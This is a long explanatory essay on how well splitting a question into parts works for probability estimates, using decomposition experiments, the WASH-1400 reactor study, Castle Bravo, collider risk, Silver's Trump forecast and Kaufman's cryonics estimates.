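Even a complete tree may not give a better estimate than a single guess. The best evidence that splitting a question into parts can help comes from *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), which asked 280 people about ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents a year in the United States. Some people guessed the quantity directly. Others estimated several components, and the researchers calculated the answer from those. The table shows the typical error as a factor, so 2 means an answer twice or half the true value.

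| Quantity | Direct guess | Split into parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
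| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The true answers to the last six questions are in the millions or billions. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps with very large, unfamiliar numbers and often does harm otherwise. That is a fair summary of the averages, but five of the ten differences are small enough to be due to chance. Splitting clearly helped with the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and clearly hurt only with the immigrants.

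The immigrant example is more useful for anyone building a tree. Splitting a question helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but here people were as unsure about each component as about the total. Their errors in the components also tended to go in the same direction, so multiplying the components compounded the errors instead of cancelling them.

MacGregor and Armstrong expect people to have similar trouble with very small numbers, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year. None of their ten questions involved a number that small, so applying their result to a tiny probability of extinction is a guess.

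Other experiments have been less favourable to splitting a question into parts. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, asked people for best guesses and ranges for quantities from an almanac. Some answered directly, some split the question into components that the researchers supplied, and some chose their own components. Splitting did not significantly improve accuracy or calibration, whoever chose the components. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, while those who split the question tended to guess too high.

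One way of splitting probabilities has done better. A forecaster who wants the probability of A picks a related event B and estimates the probability of A with B and without it:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

In two experiments with 32 general knowledge questions, *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* found that business students were more accurate with this method than when they answered directly, and more consistent when they answered the same questions again. The suggested reason is that combining the estimates reduces random error. Suppose B has a known probability of 0.5 and the forecaster's two conditional estimates are each typically off by 0.1, independently. The combined estimate is typically off by about 0.07, because the errors partly cancel.

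This formula averages over two cases, whereas a chain of necessary steps multiplies its estimates, so an error in any step changes the final answer by the same proportion. The students' success is therefore better evidence for the policy trees of Karger and colleagues, which average over branches, than for a long chain. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short review posted online, found hardly any direct tests of multiplied probabilities. It suggests that four forecasters could run a small test in under six hours, making 70 forecasts in total.

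### Remedies that researchers tested

Trying harder does not seem to help much. Gettys's group offered substantial payments for having good ideas or many ideas and saw no appreciable improvement. Participants who returned to a problem after a week mostly produced variations on what they had already suggested.

Making people list more causes can even backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who listed more reasons for a failure then gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who listed fewer. Finding many reasons was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that few remained. This affected people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Pham and colleagues used the same reaction to difficulty when they asked people to recall ten occasions on which they had rightly trusted their feelings.

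Pooling lists from people who worked alone gave better results. Gettys's group told participants which classes a student was taking and asked them to list the student's possible majors. On average, one person's list had a 34% chance of including the right major. Groups of four who talked to each other reached 43%, but the combined lists of four people working separately reached 54%. On the parking problem, pairs who talked did no better than one person alone. When the researchers used a computer to pass ideas between two people who did not know about each other, the pair did about 7% better than two people whose separate lists were combined. Most of the extra ideas were minor elaborations, so the main benefit came from having a second person rather than from the exchange.

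Prompts can help people think beyond their first interpretation of a problem. Gettys describes an experiment in which participants had to identify a place that has unusual smells, opens only in business hours and that people visit only briefly. Participants thought of restaurants and flower shops if the researchers first suggested a bakery, but of chemical plants and public toilets if they first suggested a dump. Asking for a place that fitted the facts "for another reason" almost removed this bias, though only among people who could think of such a place.

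People prompted with a general strategy could usually turn it into specific actions, but those prompted with only a specific action rarely worked out the general strategy behind it. This suggests that someone building a fault tree would do better to ask colleagues about broad headings, such as "ways to need fewer parking spaces", than to show them just one example. The finding also fits the car experiment, where naming a branch was enough to make people take it seriously.

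Gettys's group also built an artificial memory to suggest explanations. It worked, but people who used it produced lists no better than its own. Training people to analyse and define a problem led them to propose a wider variety of actions. The largest gains came from choosing people who were unusually good at divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. Graduate students with this ability did very well on a problem in their own field and just as well on one where their expertise was irrelevant. Gettys recommends selecting such people, training them and pooling the lists they make alone, although his group had not tested the three measures together.

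## Calculated safety: reactors, a bomb test and a particle collider

Engineers who build trees for nuclear reactors can also leave out a cause, even though they have more time and better data than students thinking about a car. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. His colleagues would estimate how likely each link was and combine the estimates. Within eight months the company decided that it could not get realistic numbers, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US nuclear regulator.

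Some experts refused to give the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, accident probabilities for a 1957 report, because doing so might suggest that such numbers were knowable. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The Commission didn't believe these figures, and blamed the difficulty of estimating accidents in which several parts fail for the same reason.

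### How the reactor study reached its number

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a much larger attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about four million dollars. American commercial reactors had by then run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel. This record was too short to show how rare melting was, because even if reactors melted once every 200 reactor-years on average, there would have been a 37% chance of seeing no melts.

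Rasmussen's team therefore calculated the risk of an accident from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. They drew event trees that began with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branched according to whether each safety system then worked. They estimated the probability at each branch with a fault tree for that system, using data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. Nobody had data on the failure of a whole emergency cooling system, but its components fail often enough for their failure rates to be estimated.

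Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the fault tree gives the emergency cooling a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. That path would lead to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team screened thousands of paths and added up the probabilities of those that could melt the core. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five either way.

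According to Bartel, this put the likelihood of accidents higher than people had expected, but the harm from most of them lower. The team calculated that a typical core melt would probably kill nobody soon afterwards, because the building around the reactor would hold back most of the radioactivity for some time. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would quickly kill 1,000 people or more, the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting an American population centre. They conceded that they could not prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total.

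### A fire and a critical review

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, call it the most serious accident up to that time at any American commercial light-water reactor (one cooled by ordinary water). Reactors have backup systems so that a single failure will not cause a disaster, but the fire disabled several supposedly independent systems at once.

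Such common causes can account for most of the risk. If each of three cooling pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fire disables all three raises the total to about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times higher, and better pumps would barely reduce it.

At the worst point, five and a half hours into the fire, the Browns Ferry operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves. Their only source of extra water was a small pump meant for a different job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. In an appendix to the final report, Rasmussen's team estimated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt.

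Lewis and colleagues thought part of that calculation was careless. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours. The appendix treated this as a random event and took five and a half hours as the average waiting time, which implied a 63% chance of an earlier failure. But the valves failed because the operators had used up the compressed air in the tank they shared. By the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next.

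Lewis, a physicist, chaired a panel of seven that the regulator appointed in 1977, after a congressman complained that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. The panel called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. But it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and it was certain that the error bounds were too narrow. It found thin data, some wrong statistics, and omissions that biased the estimate in opposite directions. Rasmussen's team had not dealt adequately with common causes, which tends to make an estimate too low. The team had also not allowed for operators' ability to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry did, which makes an estimate too high. The panel was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the team had claimed.

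The panel disagreed about how much the tree had left out. Nobody had found an important new path to a core melt since the study appeared, so some members thought the missing paths could raise the total by a small multiple at most. But some also had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Such a feeling can't supply a better estimate, but it is a fair reason to widen the error bounds when it comes from people who know reactors well. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the risk was far below the level that the accident record alone could rule out.

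In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right, although nobody could measure whether they were. By contrast, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which was written for the electricity industry's research institute and draws on earlier critiques, argues that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. It also estimates that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study was overconfident.

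In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most politicians and journalists had read. It also agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Bartel notes that the commission still thought the study offered important insights, but warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study.

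### Three Mile Island and the later record

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve then opened to let out the rising pressure and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for hours. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps they needed. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

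Before the study, people working on reactor safety had worried mainly about large pipes bursting. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more and that human error was an important part of the risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect these findings. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study regained its credibility after the accident because it had "prophetically" identified the weaknesses that led to the accident.

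"Prophetically" gives the team too much credit, because it had not foreseen that operators would switch off the pumps, and the pressurised-water reactor it analysed, at Surry in Virginia, had a different design of steam generator. But the regulator could already tell from the tree in 1975 that it should study small leaks and train operators to handle them, without knowing the exact sequence or the right total.

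The estimate of 1 in 20,000 is harder to judge. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors running for most of the time since the study, or somewhat over 4,000 reactor-years, with one partial melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%, so the record does not refute the estimate. The record fits more closely with a rate five times higher, which is at the edge of the study's own error bounds. If the rate were 12 times lower, as the industry-side critique might suggest, the chance of at least one melt would be below 2%.

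How well the worldwide record fits the study's rate depends heavily on how one counts the melts. Light-water reactors have run for very roughly 15,000 reactor-years, for which the study's rate implies 0.75 melts. Four cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. If the four were independent, the chance of so many at the study's rate would be under 1%, and the study would look badly wrong. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If those count as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of at least two is about 17%.

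Differences in design and location also make the comparison rough. Rasmussen's team analysed only two American plants in detail, and warned against applying their figure to future reactors, which they expected to be safer. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, was a Soviet design that used graphite and fell outside the study. The Fukushima reactors were closer in design to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants studied, but they stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

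Forty years later, Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel, found no important accident sequence that the study had missed, and he judged its frequencies roughly right. His judgement is easier to accept for accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, the study's main subject, than for fires and floods. The team had recognised the serious danger of a plant losing all its electricity, which is what happened at Fukushima. But a tree can include the right failure and still give it too low a probability because the modeller has missed one of its causes.

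### A bomb that was much too strong

The designers of a new kind of bomb have to predict its first explosion without the years of operating experience that engineers can use to revise a reactor study. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT (megatons), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

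The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium is a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses. The designers had counted on this reaction but assumed that the other form, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and much more energy. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction.

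An overlooked process can also make a bomb weaker than expected. Five weeks later, in the same series of tests, another team predicted a yield of about 1 megaton and got 0.11, because neutrons from the bomb's first stage heated the second stage too early. Both results fell outside the range predicted for them.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use Castle Bravo to illustrate one of three ways a scientific argument can fail. The bomb's designers had an adequate theory of the relevant nuclear physics but built too narrow a model from it. The theory can also be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Or someone can make a mistake in the calculation. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected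 metric ones. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each way, its chance of failing in at least one is about 3 in 1,000.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A published risk estimate tells a reader how likely a disaster is if the argument behind the estimate is sound. The reader also needs to allow for the chance that it isn't. Call the disaster X. It can happen whether the argument is sound or flawed, so its probability is a weighted average over the two cases, as in the method that helped business students with general knowledge questions:

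P(X) = P(X given sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the report's calculation until the first term was zero would still leave the risk at about one in a million.

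The correction matters much less when the calculated risk is higher. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the reactor study contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, a core melts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 7,000, which is less than three times as high, even though the assumed chance of a flaw is a hundred times greater than in the previous example.

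Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is already close to zero, allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but there is almost no room below it. They also consider whether their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million.

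The formula is correct, but using it requires an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues start from a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But most errors in a paper on the safety of an experiment would not make the experiment dangerous. A reader who counts every error as a flaw should therefore use a much smaller probability of disaster given a flaw than one who counts only major errors. Otherwise, the result would exaggerate the risk.

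### Whether the collider was dangerous

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Critics of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had feared among other things that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

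The best-known reply is that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars all the time, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. Like the argument that humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on estimates of natural risks, this one does not require a list of everything that might go wrong. But the comparison is imperfect, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through, while a head-on collision in a machine can leave something slow enough to stay on Earth.

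An influential analysis for the Brookhaven collider allowed for this difference and put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. They also point to a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had not accounted for how only people on surviving planets can look at the evidence.

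This example is weaker than it looks. Thomas's view of survival as evidence seems right, and on that view the supposed flaw was not a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a new calculation, and their limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year, was lower than the original. A mistake in an argument for safety does not imply that its conclusion is false.

This is also why the one-in-a-million example does not show that the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that keeping expected deaths below 1,000 among 6.5 billion people requires a risk below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a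 flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

A physicist could reasonably put the probability much lower. Even if the safety report contained an error, the collider would have to create black holes, and they would have to survive and grow fast enough to matter. But her figure would be a judgement about physics that nobody has observed, so the calculation would still depend on something close to intuition. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but people on both sides expected that, so it is little evidence for either side.

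Ord and colleagues accept that further arguments can reduce the risk from error. Suppose two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance when both are flawed, the risk from error is one in a billion, a thousand times lower than with one argument. But if the second argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed when the first is, perhaps because they share an assumption, the risk is one in ten million.

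They praise a 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for building its case in this way. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they don't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, and the Earth has survived. If they also lose their charge, they could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to catch them. Any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old stars of these types.

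Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No one should have that much confidence in a chain of human reasoning. The survival of old stars is more reassuring than the figure, because it would still be evidence of safety if the theory of evaporation were wrong. But the arguments are not fully independent, since the same two physicists put them together and a mistake about how black holes grow could undermine the argument from the stars. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations separately and that a second team try to show the experiment is dangerous.

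## Trump's 2016 nomination and the multiplying of stages

Election forecasters learn the outcome within months, whereas a physicist may never learn how close a safety estimate came to the true risk. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it the following year, and critics have cited the forecast ever since as an example of how multiplying the probabilities of stages can go wrong.

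Silver called his article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.0156, or about 2%.

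Bettors also thought Trump would probably lose, but were less sure. On 6 August, The Washington Times (2015) reported that one bookmaker was offering odds of 7 to 1 on him, which imply a 12.5% chance. Bookmakers build a profit into their odds, so the implied chances of the nine candidates in the report add up to about 119%. Scaling them down to 100% leaves Trump with about 10.5%, roughly five times Silver's figure. Bettors still rated Trump's chances higher than Silver did in January 2016. Silver put him at 12% or 13% that month, according to Morris's (2016) *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, while The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* reported in the middle of the month that he had a 34% chance on the betting exchange Betfair.

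The bookmaker's August figure for Trump's chance of winning was about five times Silver's. Trump's win therefore counts against Silver, but a single outcome can't show that his reasoning was bad.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, tests the forecast better by looking at it in March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied that Trump had a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable, but he objects to the claim that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

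Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a tiny probability the multiple-stage fallacy, and thinks it usually involves three mistakes. The forecaster fails to make the probability of each stage conditional on the earlier ones. She overlooks other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages she multiplies are not necessary. And she avoids probabilities close to 0 or 1, so she can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't adjust far enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

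To illustrate the reluctance to use extreme numbers, he guessed that the market's 74% reflected chances of roughly 90% that Trump would collect enough delegates and 80% that he would then win the convention. He says such figures would sound overconfident without a market to back them up.

The actual prices looked quite different. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, reports that by the end of 15 March the markets had Trump at 80%. Traders saw a 64% chance that he would win on the convention's first ballot, which requires a majority of delegates. If he fell short, they gave him about a 44% chance of winning on a later ballot:

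0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44 = 0.80

None of these inputs seems overconfident. The total is high because Trump had two ways to win. Overlooked routes may have mattered a great deal in Silver's forecast, though Yudkowsky thought they had not mattered much. Suppose Silver's last two stages were winning a majority of delegates and winning a contested convention. Trump needed only one of these, so two estimates of 50% should give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, almost exactly the market's figure. Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. Silver may instead have meant that the party could refuse to nominate a candidate with a majority. In that case Trump needed to pass the last stage too, but 50% was far too low an estimate for it.

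### How a common cause links the stages

A common cause can link the stages of a campaign, just as the Browns Ferry fire linked a reactor's safety systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 0.9 chance of passing any stage, and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. Nobody knows at the start which kind he is, so a forecaster who considers any single stage will correctly give him a 50% chance of passing it. But the chance that he passes all six is:

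0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 0.27

This is 17 times the answer she would get by multiplying six 50% estimates. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Stage | Chance of passing, as judged at the start | Chance of passing, given success so far | Chance of passing this and all earlier stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 82.0% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
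| 4 | 50% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90.0% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 90.0% | 26.6% |

Passing the first stage raises the chance that the candidate is strong from 50% to 90%. After four successes he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 81%, compared with 25% from simple multiplication.

The example exaggerates how different candidates are, but a much smaller difference still matters. If a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance at each stage, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, the chance of passing all six stages is about 6%, nearly four times the answer from simple multiplication. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 48%.

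A mistaken theory of how parties behave could have linked the stages of Trump's nomination. Many commentators believed that party leaders effectively choose the nominee ("the party decides"). If the leaders could stop Trump, they would have had several chances to do it, but if they couldn't, they would probably have failed each time. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, complains that commentators treated this idea as a fact rather than a hypothesis that still needed testing. Someone who took it for granted would have underestimated Trump's chance at every stage for the same reason.

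### What Silver thought had gone wrong

Silver published his own explanation in May 2016. Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that Silver said the early forecasts had been educated guesses, whereas nearly everything else on the site came from a statistical model. He said that he and his colleagues had been "basically acting like pundits" and, like pundits, had been slow to change their minds.

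They had no model because they had too little data. Morris reports that the present way of choosing nominees dates only from 1972, so there had been eleven Republican contests before 2016. Even if an outsider like Trump had a 10% chance in each contest, there would be a 31% chance that none won in eleven. The record made Trump an underdog but didn't justify a figure as low as 2%, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver came to much the same view. Silver also said he had learned too much from a single case. During the previous campaign he had criticised experts for writing off another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. In 2015 Silver was himself overconfident in dismissing Trump. He warned that people might now overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump.

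Silver's explanation seems right but incomplete. Relying on guesses helps explain why the 50% figures were poor, but a statistical model can also treat linked stages as independent. Morris doubts that a model built on so little data would have done much better. The episode also doesn't show whether intuition or explicit models forecast better. Silver's stages looked like an explicit model, but every number in it was an intuition, and multiplying them made the result seem more precise than it was.

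Wang suspects a less technical cause, which is that Silver's team disliked Trump and so resisted the evidence for him. He describes their retreat from the six stages as gradual and grudging. Readers can't check the team's motives, but they can check Yudkowsky's related point that someone who wants an event to look unlikely will be tempted to list more stages.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky was harshest about a different calculation, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, had tried to work out whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, listed 27 ways this could fail, from mistakes in the paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to revive him, and added four catch-all entries. He decided that certain revival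 would be worth about $10,000 a year to him. Membership and life insurance cost about $300 a year, so he would sign up if the chance of revival was at least 3%.

Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of using unconditional probabilities, but a footnote to Kaufman's list explains that each figure assumes nothing earlier on the list has gone wrong. For example, the figure for his cryonics company going out of business assumes that society has survived. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman wonders whether Yudkowsky missed the footnote.

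Kaufman concedes that it is hard to adjust far enough. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful business, which would make many of the later failures less likely too. Kaufman had made some adjustments of this kind. He thought the cost of running a revived mind on a computer was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that had got that far would have cheap, powerful computers. But nobody can imagine some thirty successes in enough detail to be sure of having adjusted properly for each.

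Yudkowsky also accused Kaufman of ignoring alternative routes to revival. Kaufman had assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and simulating it. The main alternative is to revive the body, but the chemicals that protect it during freezing are toxic, and Kaufman put the chance of reviving it below 0.1%. If he is right, leaving out that route makes little difference.

Kaufman's own data help to test whether people avoid extreme numbers. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (Kaufman, 2012) describes how Kaufman and five friends went through 24 possible causes of failure on a bus ride home from New York. Their estimates of success ranged from 65% to Kaufman's own, about 1 in 1,500. An estimate of 65% is equivalent to about a 98% chance of success at each of the 24 steps, so at least one person was willing to use extreme numbers. Kaufman's estimate is equivalent to about 74% at each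 step. Using the list did not commit anyone to a low estimate, though six friends are not a representative sample.

A shorter list does not guarantee a higher estimate either. *Cryonics Probabilties*, Kaufman's spreadsheet of estimates, includes another person's breakdown that lists only seven causes of failure and gives a 29% chance of success. That is less than half the chance that the most optimistic person on the bus reached with 24 causes.

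Kaufman disagreed most with the others about whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters in the brain. He thought there was a 95% chance that they don't, largely because of a neuroscientist's online comment, while the other five gave figures between 0% and 60%. Changing that number alone to 0% would raise his estimated chance of revival twentyfold, to about 1 in 75, which would still be too low for him to sign up. A critic who wants to change his decision therefore has to dispute several of his numbers, and can see which ones.

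Readers found real faults in the list. Kaufman first gave a 40% chance that the company storing his body would accidentally let it thaw, but cut this to 5% when someone pointed out that a frozen body takes a long time to warm up. His original catch-all entries together gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later accepted was too high. People in the car experiment gave the catch-all too low a probability, but Kaufman had several catch-alls, and modest figures for each can add up to a large total.

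The correction did not satisfy Yudkowsky. In the discussion of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called the list a trick that exploits unpacking, the effect that support theory describes. He said he could make success look almost certain by lumping the failures together and listing many ways to succeed. This is a fair objection to asking strangers for 24 numbers and presenting the product as their considered view. It applies less to Kaufman, who says he wanted cryonics to work and set his threshold before he built the model.

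### What multiplication gets right

Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned by multiplying stages and advises everyone else not to do it. This advice goes too far, because the chain rule of probability is exact for any number of factors. The fallacy is using the wrong probabilities or treating optional steps as necessary. Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss an argument merely for having stages, even if it makes neither mistake. A critic should have to say which number is wrong or which step is unnecessary.

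Kaufman argues that breaking a question into stages usually helps. He gives the example of businesses predicting how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate what share will click, what share of those will open an account, and so on, which he says works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can measure each share among the people who passed the previous step, so its figures are already conditional. A forecaster estimating in advance the chance of a candidate's fifth victory has to do the conditioning in her head.

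People who forecast one-off events might provide better support. One comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments. The participant recalled that the top forecasters used such breakdowns "all the time" and that nobody thought them inaccurate. If so, some of the people with the best records disagree with Yudkowsky's advice. But the report is second-hand and anonymous, and it doesn't compare forecasts made with and without breakdowns. The top forecasters might have been just as accurate without them, or might have adjusted the product whenever it looked wrong.

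### The same mistake in reverse

Listing alternative routes can make an event look too likely, just as listing necessary steps can make it look too unlikely. Suppose someone names ten independent ways a disaster could happen and casually gives each a 10% chance. The chance of at least one happening is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each really has a 2% chance, the combined chance is about 18%.

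A common cause can also make the total too high. Suppose all ten routes depend on the same weakness in a country's government, which has a 20% chance of existing. If it exists, each route has a 50% chance of leading to disaster, and otherwise none can. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of disaster is now just under 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the weakness doesn't exist.

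One comment on the cryonics estimates shows that a questioner could push people towards a low or a high estimate. If people refuse to go above 99% for any step, their chance of success over a hundred necessary steps will come out below 37%. The chance will come out above 63% if they are asked instead about a hundred independent routes to success and refuse to go below 1% for any of them.

Pessimists can misuse a chain of necessary steps as easily as sceptics can, by describing a good outcome as one that requires many separate successes. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of success, and a critic divides it into 24 steps that must all go right. Giving each step a 95% chance sounds generous, but the product is only 29%. Each step would need a chance of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and an estimate that high sounds overconfident.

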